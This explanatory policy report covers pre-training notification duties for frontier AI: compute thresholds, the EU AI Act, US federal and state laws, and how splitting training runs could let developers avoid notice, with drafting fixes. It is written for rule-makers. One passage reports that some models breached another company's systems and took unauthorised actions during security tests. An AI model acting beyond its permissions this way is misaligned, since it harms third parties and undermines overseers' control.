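# How Frontier AI Developers Could Avoid Pre-Training Notification Duties, and How Rules Could Prevent It

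## What is a pre-training notification duty, and what sets it off?

A pre-training notification duty is a legal requirement that an AI developer tell a public authority about a very large training run before it starts, or at the latest before it ends. A training run is one continuous execution of the procedure that adjusts an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The duty gives officials time to prepare for a powerful new model, examine the plans for it and, where the law allows, halt the work. Lawmakers usually base the trigger on how much computation the training will use. The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty, while the laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

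If the definitions in such a law have loopholes, a developer can avoid the duty without lying. The loopholes depend on how developers build a model and count the computation.

### From small experiments to a finished model

A language model is a network of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Developers first choose a design and train many small versions to learn which settings are worth spending more money on. They then begin the large pre-training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe this as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities. It usually lasts two to four months, according to *Training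 Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Erben and colleagues report that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Developers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which training can resume. Each checkpoint is also a model that a developer can store for a year or train further on other machines, so it can be unclear when a training run has ended.

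After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller, selected datasets and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure reinforces whatever earned a high score. These stages used to need little computation. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put fine-tuning at typically about 1% of pre-training computation. A year later, Erben, Heim and colleagues cited an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the whole budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By August 2026, reinforcement learning had become a large project of its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's "largest planned frontier RL run" was on hold. OpenAI gave no figure for the run's size, but a law that covers only pre-training now rests on the doubtful assumption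 that later stages use little computation.

Much of a developer's computing never goes into a released model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and unreleased models. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

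### Counting the computation

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A threshold in FLOP is a total, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

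There are two standard ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one. Predicting each token takes the model about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, comes out at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

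The alternative starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its own methods, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, they perform 10^4 × 2.59 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

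Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design where it can, because the hardware method often requires guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it does not require developers to reveal their model's design or dataset size. They would still ask for estimates from both methods so that officials can compare them, although honest estimates often differ somewhat.

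### Why compute became the trigger

A duty that arises before training needs a test that a developer can apply to a model that does not yet exist, which rules out capability tests and user counts. But a developer knows roughly how many chips it has reserved and for how long, and can put the planned figures into either formula to estimate training compute. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the result without seeing trade secrets. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

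Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. The link rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors and tend to be more capable. But according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter that brings a model to officials' attention, and that later tests should be used to assess its risk.

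Heim and Koessler also count resistance to circumvention among compute's advantages, because a developer that uses less of it gets a weaker model. But capability depends on the operations the chips perform, and a legal definition may count only some of them. A developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP under a rule that counts only half of them gives up no capability. Erben and colleagues nearly conceded this in 2025, when they warned that each definition of cumulative compute creates an incentive for designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

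### Why notice must come early

Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that before governments asked for advance information, they learned of powerful new models from companies' blog posts. Early notice lets government testing institutes reserve staff for the month when training ends and lets security agencies help protect the computing cluster from theft or sabotage.

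A government that wants to be able to halt a training run may have too little time if the duty arises only when the run crosses a compute threshold. In July 2024 xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in under three days. If the developer then had a couple of weeks to file the form, the run could be over before the notice arrived. Erben and colleagues judge notice on the first day of training "late for prevention", because the developer has by then committed its resources. They favour notice in the last days or weeks before the start, when the developer has settled the configuration and reserved the chips. Three to twelve months ahead, the developer is still planning its data centres, and any estimate is very uncertain.

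Blocking a model's release may not be enough, because a model can cause harm while it is still in development. In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Developers can therefore stop training, but these companies decided for themselves when to pause and for how long. More than 1,100 employees of four leading developers had asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed, but officials could hardly apply it to training runs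 they don't know about.

Early notice does have a real weakness: there is no model to examine yet. Erben and colleagues accept that information from this stage may be of limited use for assessing risk, and propose a short first notice with fuller reports after training. What the first one can contain is a plan. Belfield's list includes:

- the expected start and end dates, and the expected compute in FLOP;
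- a description of the training data;
- the capabilities that the developer expects, and whether they will approach any risk threshold;
- the location and ownership of the computing cluster, and its security;
- the arrangements for monitoring the model during training, and the teams that will test it.

Officials can check several of these items against one another. A run's length, compute and dataset size should be roughly proportional, and an official who finds that they are not has a reason to ask questions. Erben and colleagues would add the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest planned duration, which are the inputs to the hardware formula. Companies may regard much of this as commercially sensitive, and Belfield suggests that they give some of it only to governments.

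### The five parts of a duty

Any notification rule must specify who must notify, what the rule counts, how much of that triggers the duty, when the duty arises and where it applies. A developer owes notice only if its case meets all five conditions, so any lawful way to avoid giving notice of a very large training effort leaves at least one of them unmet. The table gives a narrow and a wider wording of each condition.

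| Part | A narrow wording | What it leaves out | A wording that would include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The company that conducts the run | Runs by an affiliate or a contractor | The developer, its affiliates and anyone who trains on its behalf |
| What | A single training run | An effort that consists of several runs, or that resumes from a checkpoint | All runs that contribute to one intended model |
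| How much | More than 10^25 FLOP in pre-training | Reinforcement learning and the generation of training data | More than 10^25 FLOP over every stage that contributes to the model |
| When | Before the start of a run that the developer plans to take over the threshold | A run that outgrows a smaller plan | As soon as the developer expects, or ought to expect, to cross the threshold |
| Where | Runs on chips inside the country | Runs on rented chips abroad | Any run by a developer that is based or sells in the country, wherever the chips are |

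If a foreign affiliate continues training from its parent's checkpoint, whether the duty applies depends jointly on how the rule defines who, what and where. Most of the public argument is about the compute threshold, but 10^25 FLOP has no fixed meaning until the rule also specifies the object and the stages that count. Wider wording has a drawback too. If a rule counted every experiment that informed a model, the total could be several times that of the final run, judging by Denain and Wu's spending figures. Erben and colleagues would leave out experiments that the developer discards.

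### Avoidance and breach

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer stops training a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid filing a notice. This is lawful planning. The developer has built a smaller model than it might have, and a legislature that sets a threshold accepts that some developers will stay just below it.

Another developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, saves a checkpoint, and some months later uses the same amount again to train it further. If the law refers to "a training run" without defining the term, the developer's lawyers can argue in good faith that there were two runs and that neither reached the threshold, while a regulator can argue in equally good faith that there was a single run that did. The developer is relying on an unclear rule, and nobody knows whether it owed notice until a court or an official guideline settles what the term means.

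If the law instead counts cumulative compute across all training runs for one model, the same facts give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer that stays silent clearly breaches the duty. Erben and colleagues describe how a developer may commit such a breach by reporting less compute than it used or by not declaring the model at all.

A developer that lawfully stays outside the duty does not break the law just because it wanted to escape the duty. Its motive matters only if the legislature has added an anti-avoidance clause, which disregards arrangements made to escape a duty. Legislators can rewrite an unclear rule and lower a threshold that proves too high. But better wording does little to stop a developer from hiding a run that plainly counts, so the regulator needs an independent way to find out that the run took place.

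## Which laws require notice before or during training today?

Of the European and American laws in force in December 2026, only the EU's AI Act requires a developer to tell a government about a particular model before its training ends. The American state laws require companies to write safety frameworks, which describe how they handle risk in general, and to report incidents that have already happened. An official who reads all of these documents may still not know that a developer will begin its largest training run next week. The US federal government previously required reports on planned training, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

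### The European duty

The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning versatile models so capable that the harm they cause could spread through the EU's market or society. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it is equivalent to them. Article 51 presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

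The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the developer, legally the "provider", to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

Because knowledge is enough, the duty can arise before training starts. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore asks developers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins. A developer whose estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the developer should keep tracking its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, including after release, and notify if the forecast rises above the threshold. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they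 do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, including how firm a plan must be before a developer "knows".

Even on the Commission's reading, the notice may arrive after training has begun. Suppose a developer completes its estimate on 1 March and starts the run on 3 March. It must file by 15 March at the latest, although officials could argue that "without delay" means sooner. Article 52 also contains no waiting period, so the developer can decide to start training without a reply from the Commission.

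The notice can be very short. The European Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute, to two significant figures (2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example), and a description of how the developer estimated it. The notice can leave out nearly everything else on Belfield's list. Without the run's dates or the number of chips, officials have little to check the compute figure against.

With the notice, a developer may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risk. For instance, it can submit benchmark forecasts to show that the model will be less capable than the most advanced models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason, because needing them implies that the risk exists. The developer's obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it and the facts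 later change substantially, the developer must notify again.

### Silence, designation and fines

A developer does not postpone its other obligations by failing to notify the European Commission that it has crossed the threshold. Once the Commission learns of the model, it may designate it as one with systemic risk. According to the Commission, the duties to assess and reduce risk then apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk, which may be months earlier.

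The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The obligations then begin only when the Commission informs the developer. This is useful when a developer has kept an unusually capable model just under the threshold, but it is a poor substitute for early notice. Officials must first learn that the model exists and gather evidence of what it can do, and by then training is probably over.

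The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Developers can be fined for failing to notify or for failing to supply information that the Commission requests.

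Some very large training runs fall outside the duty because it covers only general-purpose models. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, unless it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. They give a weather-forecasting model and a chess-playing model as examples of excluded models. By the same reasoning, a model that only designs proteins could exceed 10^25 FLOP without its developer having to notify the European Commission, however dangerous its designs were.

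The Act also ties a developer's duties to placing a model on the European market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to notice for models that are "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that trains a model purely for its own research can therefore argue that it owes no notice. However, the Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. An internal model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might meet that test, but a developer could dispute whether the model was essential. The uncertainty is greatest before training, when a company may not have decided whether to release the model.

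### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 but did not change the duty to notify. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, and banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. In the official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so Articles 51 and 52 kept their wording. The omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, new powers of inspection, but these concern finished AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same company developed both the system and its underlying model.

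The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. They prefer to begin with technical discussions and use these formal powers only if discussions fail.

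The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which requires them to test their models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Mätzler writes that the supervision had been "very cooperative" until then, and that the office now expected developers to have their documents ready.

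The Commission made the requests public a week later. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies worldwide and dealt mostly with safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a consultancy's summary of reporting by the news site Euractiv, says that the larger group received questions about copyright, while selected developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. The security questions covered protection against theft by people or other AI systems, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release.

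These inquiries are preliminary and may not lead to formal investigations. The subjects reported in the press are how developers protect, test and document their models, not whether they gave notice on time. The Commission says it has received information from developers since 2025, so some notices may well have arrived without publicity. Outsiders cannot yet judge how strictly it will treat late notices. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report violations.

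### The argument over 10^25

The European threshold dates from 2023, when very few models had crossed it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act.

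The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). As of December, the threshold remains 10^25 FLOP.

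Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as leading developers use more compute. If the aim is to catch every model that can do a certain amount of harm, there is a case for lowering it as algorithms improve. The law's wording supports the first purpose, because it defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models, which the European Commission takes to mean a level that moves over time.

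Raising the threshold would also reduce early notice, because the same number triggers both the short notice and the much more expensive testing and security duties. A government that raises it to spare smaller companies the expensive duties would also stop hearing about their training plans. At 10^26 FLOP, a model the size of Llama 3.1 would no longer require a notice. Developers have to estimate their compute anyway, so the notice itself adds little work, and the complaint about burdens is really about the duties that follow it.

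### Federal rules in the United States

The closest American counterpart to the European duty was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing or intending to develop very powerful models had to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was only 10^23, so the order covered specialised biological models that the European duty can miss.

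The order also required companies to report large computing clusters, even if they had not yet decided what to train on them. This gave the government a second source of information.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department if it was doing a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do one within six months. The department would then have sent it detailed questions. Six months is far more warning than the European rule guarantees, but under the quarterly schedule, a company that decided on a run in January and began it in February might not have reported it until after the quarter ended. The proposal also used the term "training run", which leaves open how to treat a model that a company trains in several runs.

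The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department did not issue a final version.

Federal policy since then has relied on voluntary promises. Companies made commitments to the administration in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor may well learn of a large run before it starts. But the accord is not a law, and it carries no legal penalty for a signatory that begins a run without telling the government.

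Several proposals for binding rules were circulating in Washington at the end of 2026, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives, a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, a separate Senate draft, and a draft that Anthropic shared privately with Congress and Politico published in October. None is law, so none yet requires developers to report anything. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have more time to collect evidence for such a case if they knew about the model before training ended.

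### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

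California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials may therefore learn about a powerful model before its release, but generally only once it exists and the company has assessed it.

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The law therefore covers the company during the training run, but does not require it to tell the state that the run has started. California could add that requirement without creating a new category of developer.

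New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has begun to register large frontier developers, which will give officials a list of companies to watch but not of their training runs.

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own procedures in past training, but a training run can start and finish between audits.

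| Rule | Trigger | When the government hears | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | General-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP of total training compute | Within two weeks after the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, or after it crosses | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Continuing reports on current and planned training | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
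| Commerce Department's proposed rule | Training run of more than 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months | Every quarter | Never final |
| White House accord | Signature by the company | No legal duty to give notice | Voluntary |
| Federal bills and drafts of 2026 | Depends on the proposal | No duty unless Congress passes one | Not law |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Regular summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
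| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Registration of the company; incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | After incidents; independent audits every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

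## Can one training effort be split into runs that each stay below the threshold?

Yes, if the rule applies the threshold to each training run separately, because a model trained in stages from saved checkpoints ends up much the same as one trained without a pause. Rules that add up all the compute behind a model make most splitting pointless, but they can still leave gaps in timing and in the treatment of work shared by several companies.

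*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls such splitting "compute structuring", after the practice of dividing bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. A developer can split the work into sequential or parallel runs.

### In sequence

In sequential splitting, the developer divides a long training effort into stages. Each stage starts from the previous stage's final weights and uses less compute than the threshold. The stages may run under different cloud accounts or at different compute providers, the companies that rent out chips. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economical form of splitting because it changes the logistics but hardly changes the technical work.

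Splitting a run costs so little because training already proceeds in small steps. To resume, the developer needs the current weights, some running averages that guide adjustments to them, and the current position in the dataset, all of which developers normally save in a checkpoint. The next step is the same whether the pause before it lasted a second or a month. The developer pays for copying files and perhaps for chips that sit idle between stages.

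Such pauses are common in ordinary training. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues report for very large clusters, a 90-day effort includes more than 4,000 interruptions. A law that treated every restart as a new run would exempt nearly all large-scale training, even by developers who weren't trying to avoid the law. A per-run rule therefore has to define which restarts count as continuations. A limit based on time is weak because if a 30-day pause makes a new run, a developer can wait 30 days. A safer test is whether the later run starts from weights that the earlier one produced.

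### In parallel

Parallel splitting means training several parts at once and combining them. In one version, each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to keep the copies alike. Developers do the same among the chips of a single cluster. It is harder over long distances because the standard method exchanges updates after every step, and each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself. For a model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, that is roughly 810 gigabytes per step.

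Newer methods exchange updates less often. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods can cut communication by a factor of up to 500. Start-ups have used them to train models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The copies of one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The models were far smaller than frontier models and did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though it was unclear in 2025 whether the training method was the cause.

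Alternatively, a developer can train the parts with almost no contact and join them at the end. This suits "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Researchers have trained such subnetworks independently, then combined them and did some final fine-tuning. Seferis and Fist point out that nobody had shown this to work at the frontier.

Copies that keep exchanging updates belong to one training process, however many buildings they occupy. Even a per-run rule covers them, provided it does not count each site or customer account separately. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 commentary, warned of that mistake in proposals to make data centres check the identity of very large customers. If the threshold applies to each facility, anyone who wants to avoid the check can see exactly how to split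 their training. Parts that have no contact until the developer merges them can more plausibly be called separate runs.

Training at several sites is not in itself a sign of avoidance. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. The researchers expect power shortages to make this more common, because the largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts and few places can supply that much. A rule should add up the compute from all sites without treating the use of several sites as suspicious.

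### Counting by run, by model or by developer

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer plans a training effort of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, split into three equal stages. Each stage uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP and takes 40 days.

A rule that counts each run compares 4 × 10^25 with the threshold three times and never triggers.

If the rule instead counts the cumulative compute behind the model, the total is 4 × 10^25 after the first stage and 8 × 10^25 after the second. It passes 10^26 halfway through the third, on day 100 of training, when the developer has used 83% of the compute. If the rule also allows two weeks for filing, as the EU's AI Act does, the notice may arrive as late as day 114, with six days of training left.

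A rule that uses a forward estimate also counts planned compute. The developer expects to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it must give notice before stage one. If it really decides on the third stage only after finishing the second, the forecast rises only then, after two thirds of the compute has been used.

Forward estimates matter even more if the three parts train in parallel and the developer merges them at the end. Before the merge, there are three models trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, so no model exceeds the threshold until training is over.

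| What the rule counts | Three stages in sequence | Three parts merged at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | No notice | No notice |
| Compute spent on the model so far | Notice after 83% of the compute | Notice after 100% |
| Compute spent and planned for the model | Notice before stage one | Notice before the first part, if the developer already plans the merger |
| All compute that the developer uses | Depends on its other work; after 42% if that work uses as much compute as the model | The same |

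Counting compute by developer resists splitting best, because the total stays the same however the developer divides its work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about compute providers' records, which is that a customer's total use is an upper bound on the size of any single job. But that bound can be far too high, because the same chips could have carried out one large training run or many small ones, or answered users' questions. Judging by Denain and Wu's spending figures for OpenAI, a threshold on total compute could catch a company whose largest model used only about a tenth of the threshold amount.

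American lawmakers have used company-wide totals, but only to exempt smaller companies. New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on the compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million overall, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act replaced this with a revenue test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still a bill, would define "large frontier developers" as those that have revenue above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

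Under the bill and the current state laws, these tests apply only to a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $10 billion on a series of models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, would not be covered. A spending test would prevent splitting only if it could cover a company even when none of its models exceeded the compute threshold.

### How American definitions add up the stages

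President Biden's executive order applied to "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. That wording suggests counting operations per model, but the order did not define which stages belong to training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, and whether a developer that trained a model and later enlarged it had to add together the compute used for each step.

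California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate category for models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. Stages two and three of the three-stage example both exceed that amount. But this category would not have applied to them, because the stage-one model used only 4 × 10^25 operations and so was not a covered model. The bill would have covered the finished model only if its main category, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counted all three stages together.

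SB 53 is clearer. The copy of the act in AGORA's online collection, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes in the compute total the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act use almost the same words. A single developer that trains one model in three stages therefore has to add up the compute from all three.

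### The European rule of one model, one lifecycle

The European Commission also counts compute by model. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run". Any further development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the equivalent example is an effort of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP split into three stages of 4 × 10^24. Under the Commission's interpretation, the second and third stages are part of the first model's lifecycle. A provider that has planned all three should therefore notify based on the total it estimates before stage one.

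Developers could still argue about when the lifecycle begins. The guidelines allow for smaller experimental runs before the large one, so a developer might call stage one an experiment and stage two the large pre-training run. This could delay the estimate until a third of the compute had been used. It would not reduce the total, because the Commission also counts the compute used to produce any existing weights from which a model starts. The guidelines could prevent the delay by requiring an estimate before the first run whose weights the developer expects to use in the model.

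Merging the results of several foundational runs raises a similar problem. The Commission requires the provider to count the compute used to produce all the weights it combines, so the merged model's total is the full 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. However, the guidelines refer to a single large pre-training run, and this model comes from three. If the developer intends the merger from the start, it can foresee the total, and the duty should arise before the first run. If it claims to have decided on the merger later, officials need evidence that it had planned the merger earlier.

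The American wording is less clear about mergers. Combining weights takes little computation, and a developer could argue that only one of the three runs was "the original training run" and that the other two did not modify its result. A regulator could answer that the law lists what the total must include but does not exclude anything else. Legislators could settle this by adding to that list the computation used to train any other model whose weights the developer incorporates.

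A developer can also misjudge in good faith how much compute a model will take. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. A developer whose model ends up taking 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could have estimated 9.3 × 10^24 at the start, which is within that margin, and owed no notice until its forecast rose above the threshold.

### Affiliates, partners and contractors

Suppose three companies each carry out one stage. Hiring a contractor changes little under the European rule, because a company that has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market is the provider, and the Commission includes later work "on behalf of the provider" in the same lifecycle. If a consortium commissions the model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case, so the members may not know before training who should file.

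Affiliates are harder to classify. The Commission asks whether the other company acts on the provider's behalf, not whether the two have the same owner, and notes that control over the weights may be important. A subsidiary that trains its parent's model and returns it presumably acts for the parent. But a sister company that takes over the weights, trains them further and sells the result under its own name can argue that it is a separate actor.

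Even then, the earlier compute counts. The company running stage three starts from weights trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 4 × 10^24. That modification is large enough for the Commission to consider the company the provider of the modified model, with total compute of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would have to notify the Commission, but the other two might not have to, and the Commission would learn of the effort only after two thirds of the compute had been used.

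California's SB 53 defines affiliates as companies that control one another or share a controlling owner, directly or indirectly. But it counts affiliates together only when calculating revenue. The compute test applies to a "person" who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. If three sister companies each use 4 × 10^25 operations, no person meets that test under a literal reading.

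The rule for adding up stages has the same weakness, because it refers to modifications that "the developer" makes. The last company could count the original run and its own stage, totaling 8 × 10^25, and leave out its sister company's work in between. A court might well decide that the parent company, which directed all three, was the real developer. The act's definitions do not settle this question or specify who counts as a "person".

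New York copied this wording, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Three sister companies with a common plan fit that description, and three unrelated partners might too. Officials would have to prove that the plan existed.

The act also requires large frontier developers to disclose their main owners, which may help officials trace a corporate group. However, only companies that already meet the definition of a large frontier developer have to file, and the list of owners need not include sister companies. The New York office in charge may adopt further rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

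The FRONTIER Act likewise includes affiliates when it measures revenue and spending but not when it counts compute. Its definition of an affiliate also requires control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could correct it by copying California's definition.

These gaps matter little while no American law requires advance notice, but a legislature adding that duty would probably start from the same definitions. It could close the gaps by counting the compute that a developer uses "together with its affiliates", as the laws already do for revenue, plus the compute that anyone else uses to train models on the developer's behalf.

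### The risk of counting too much

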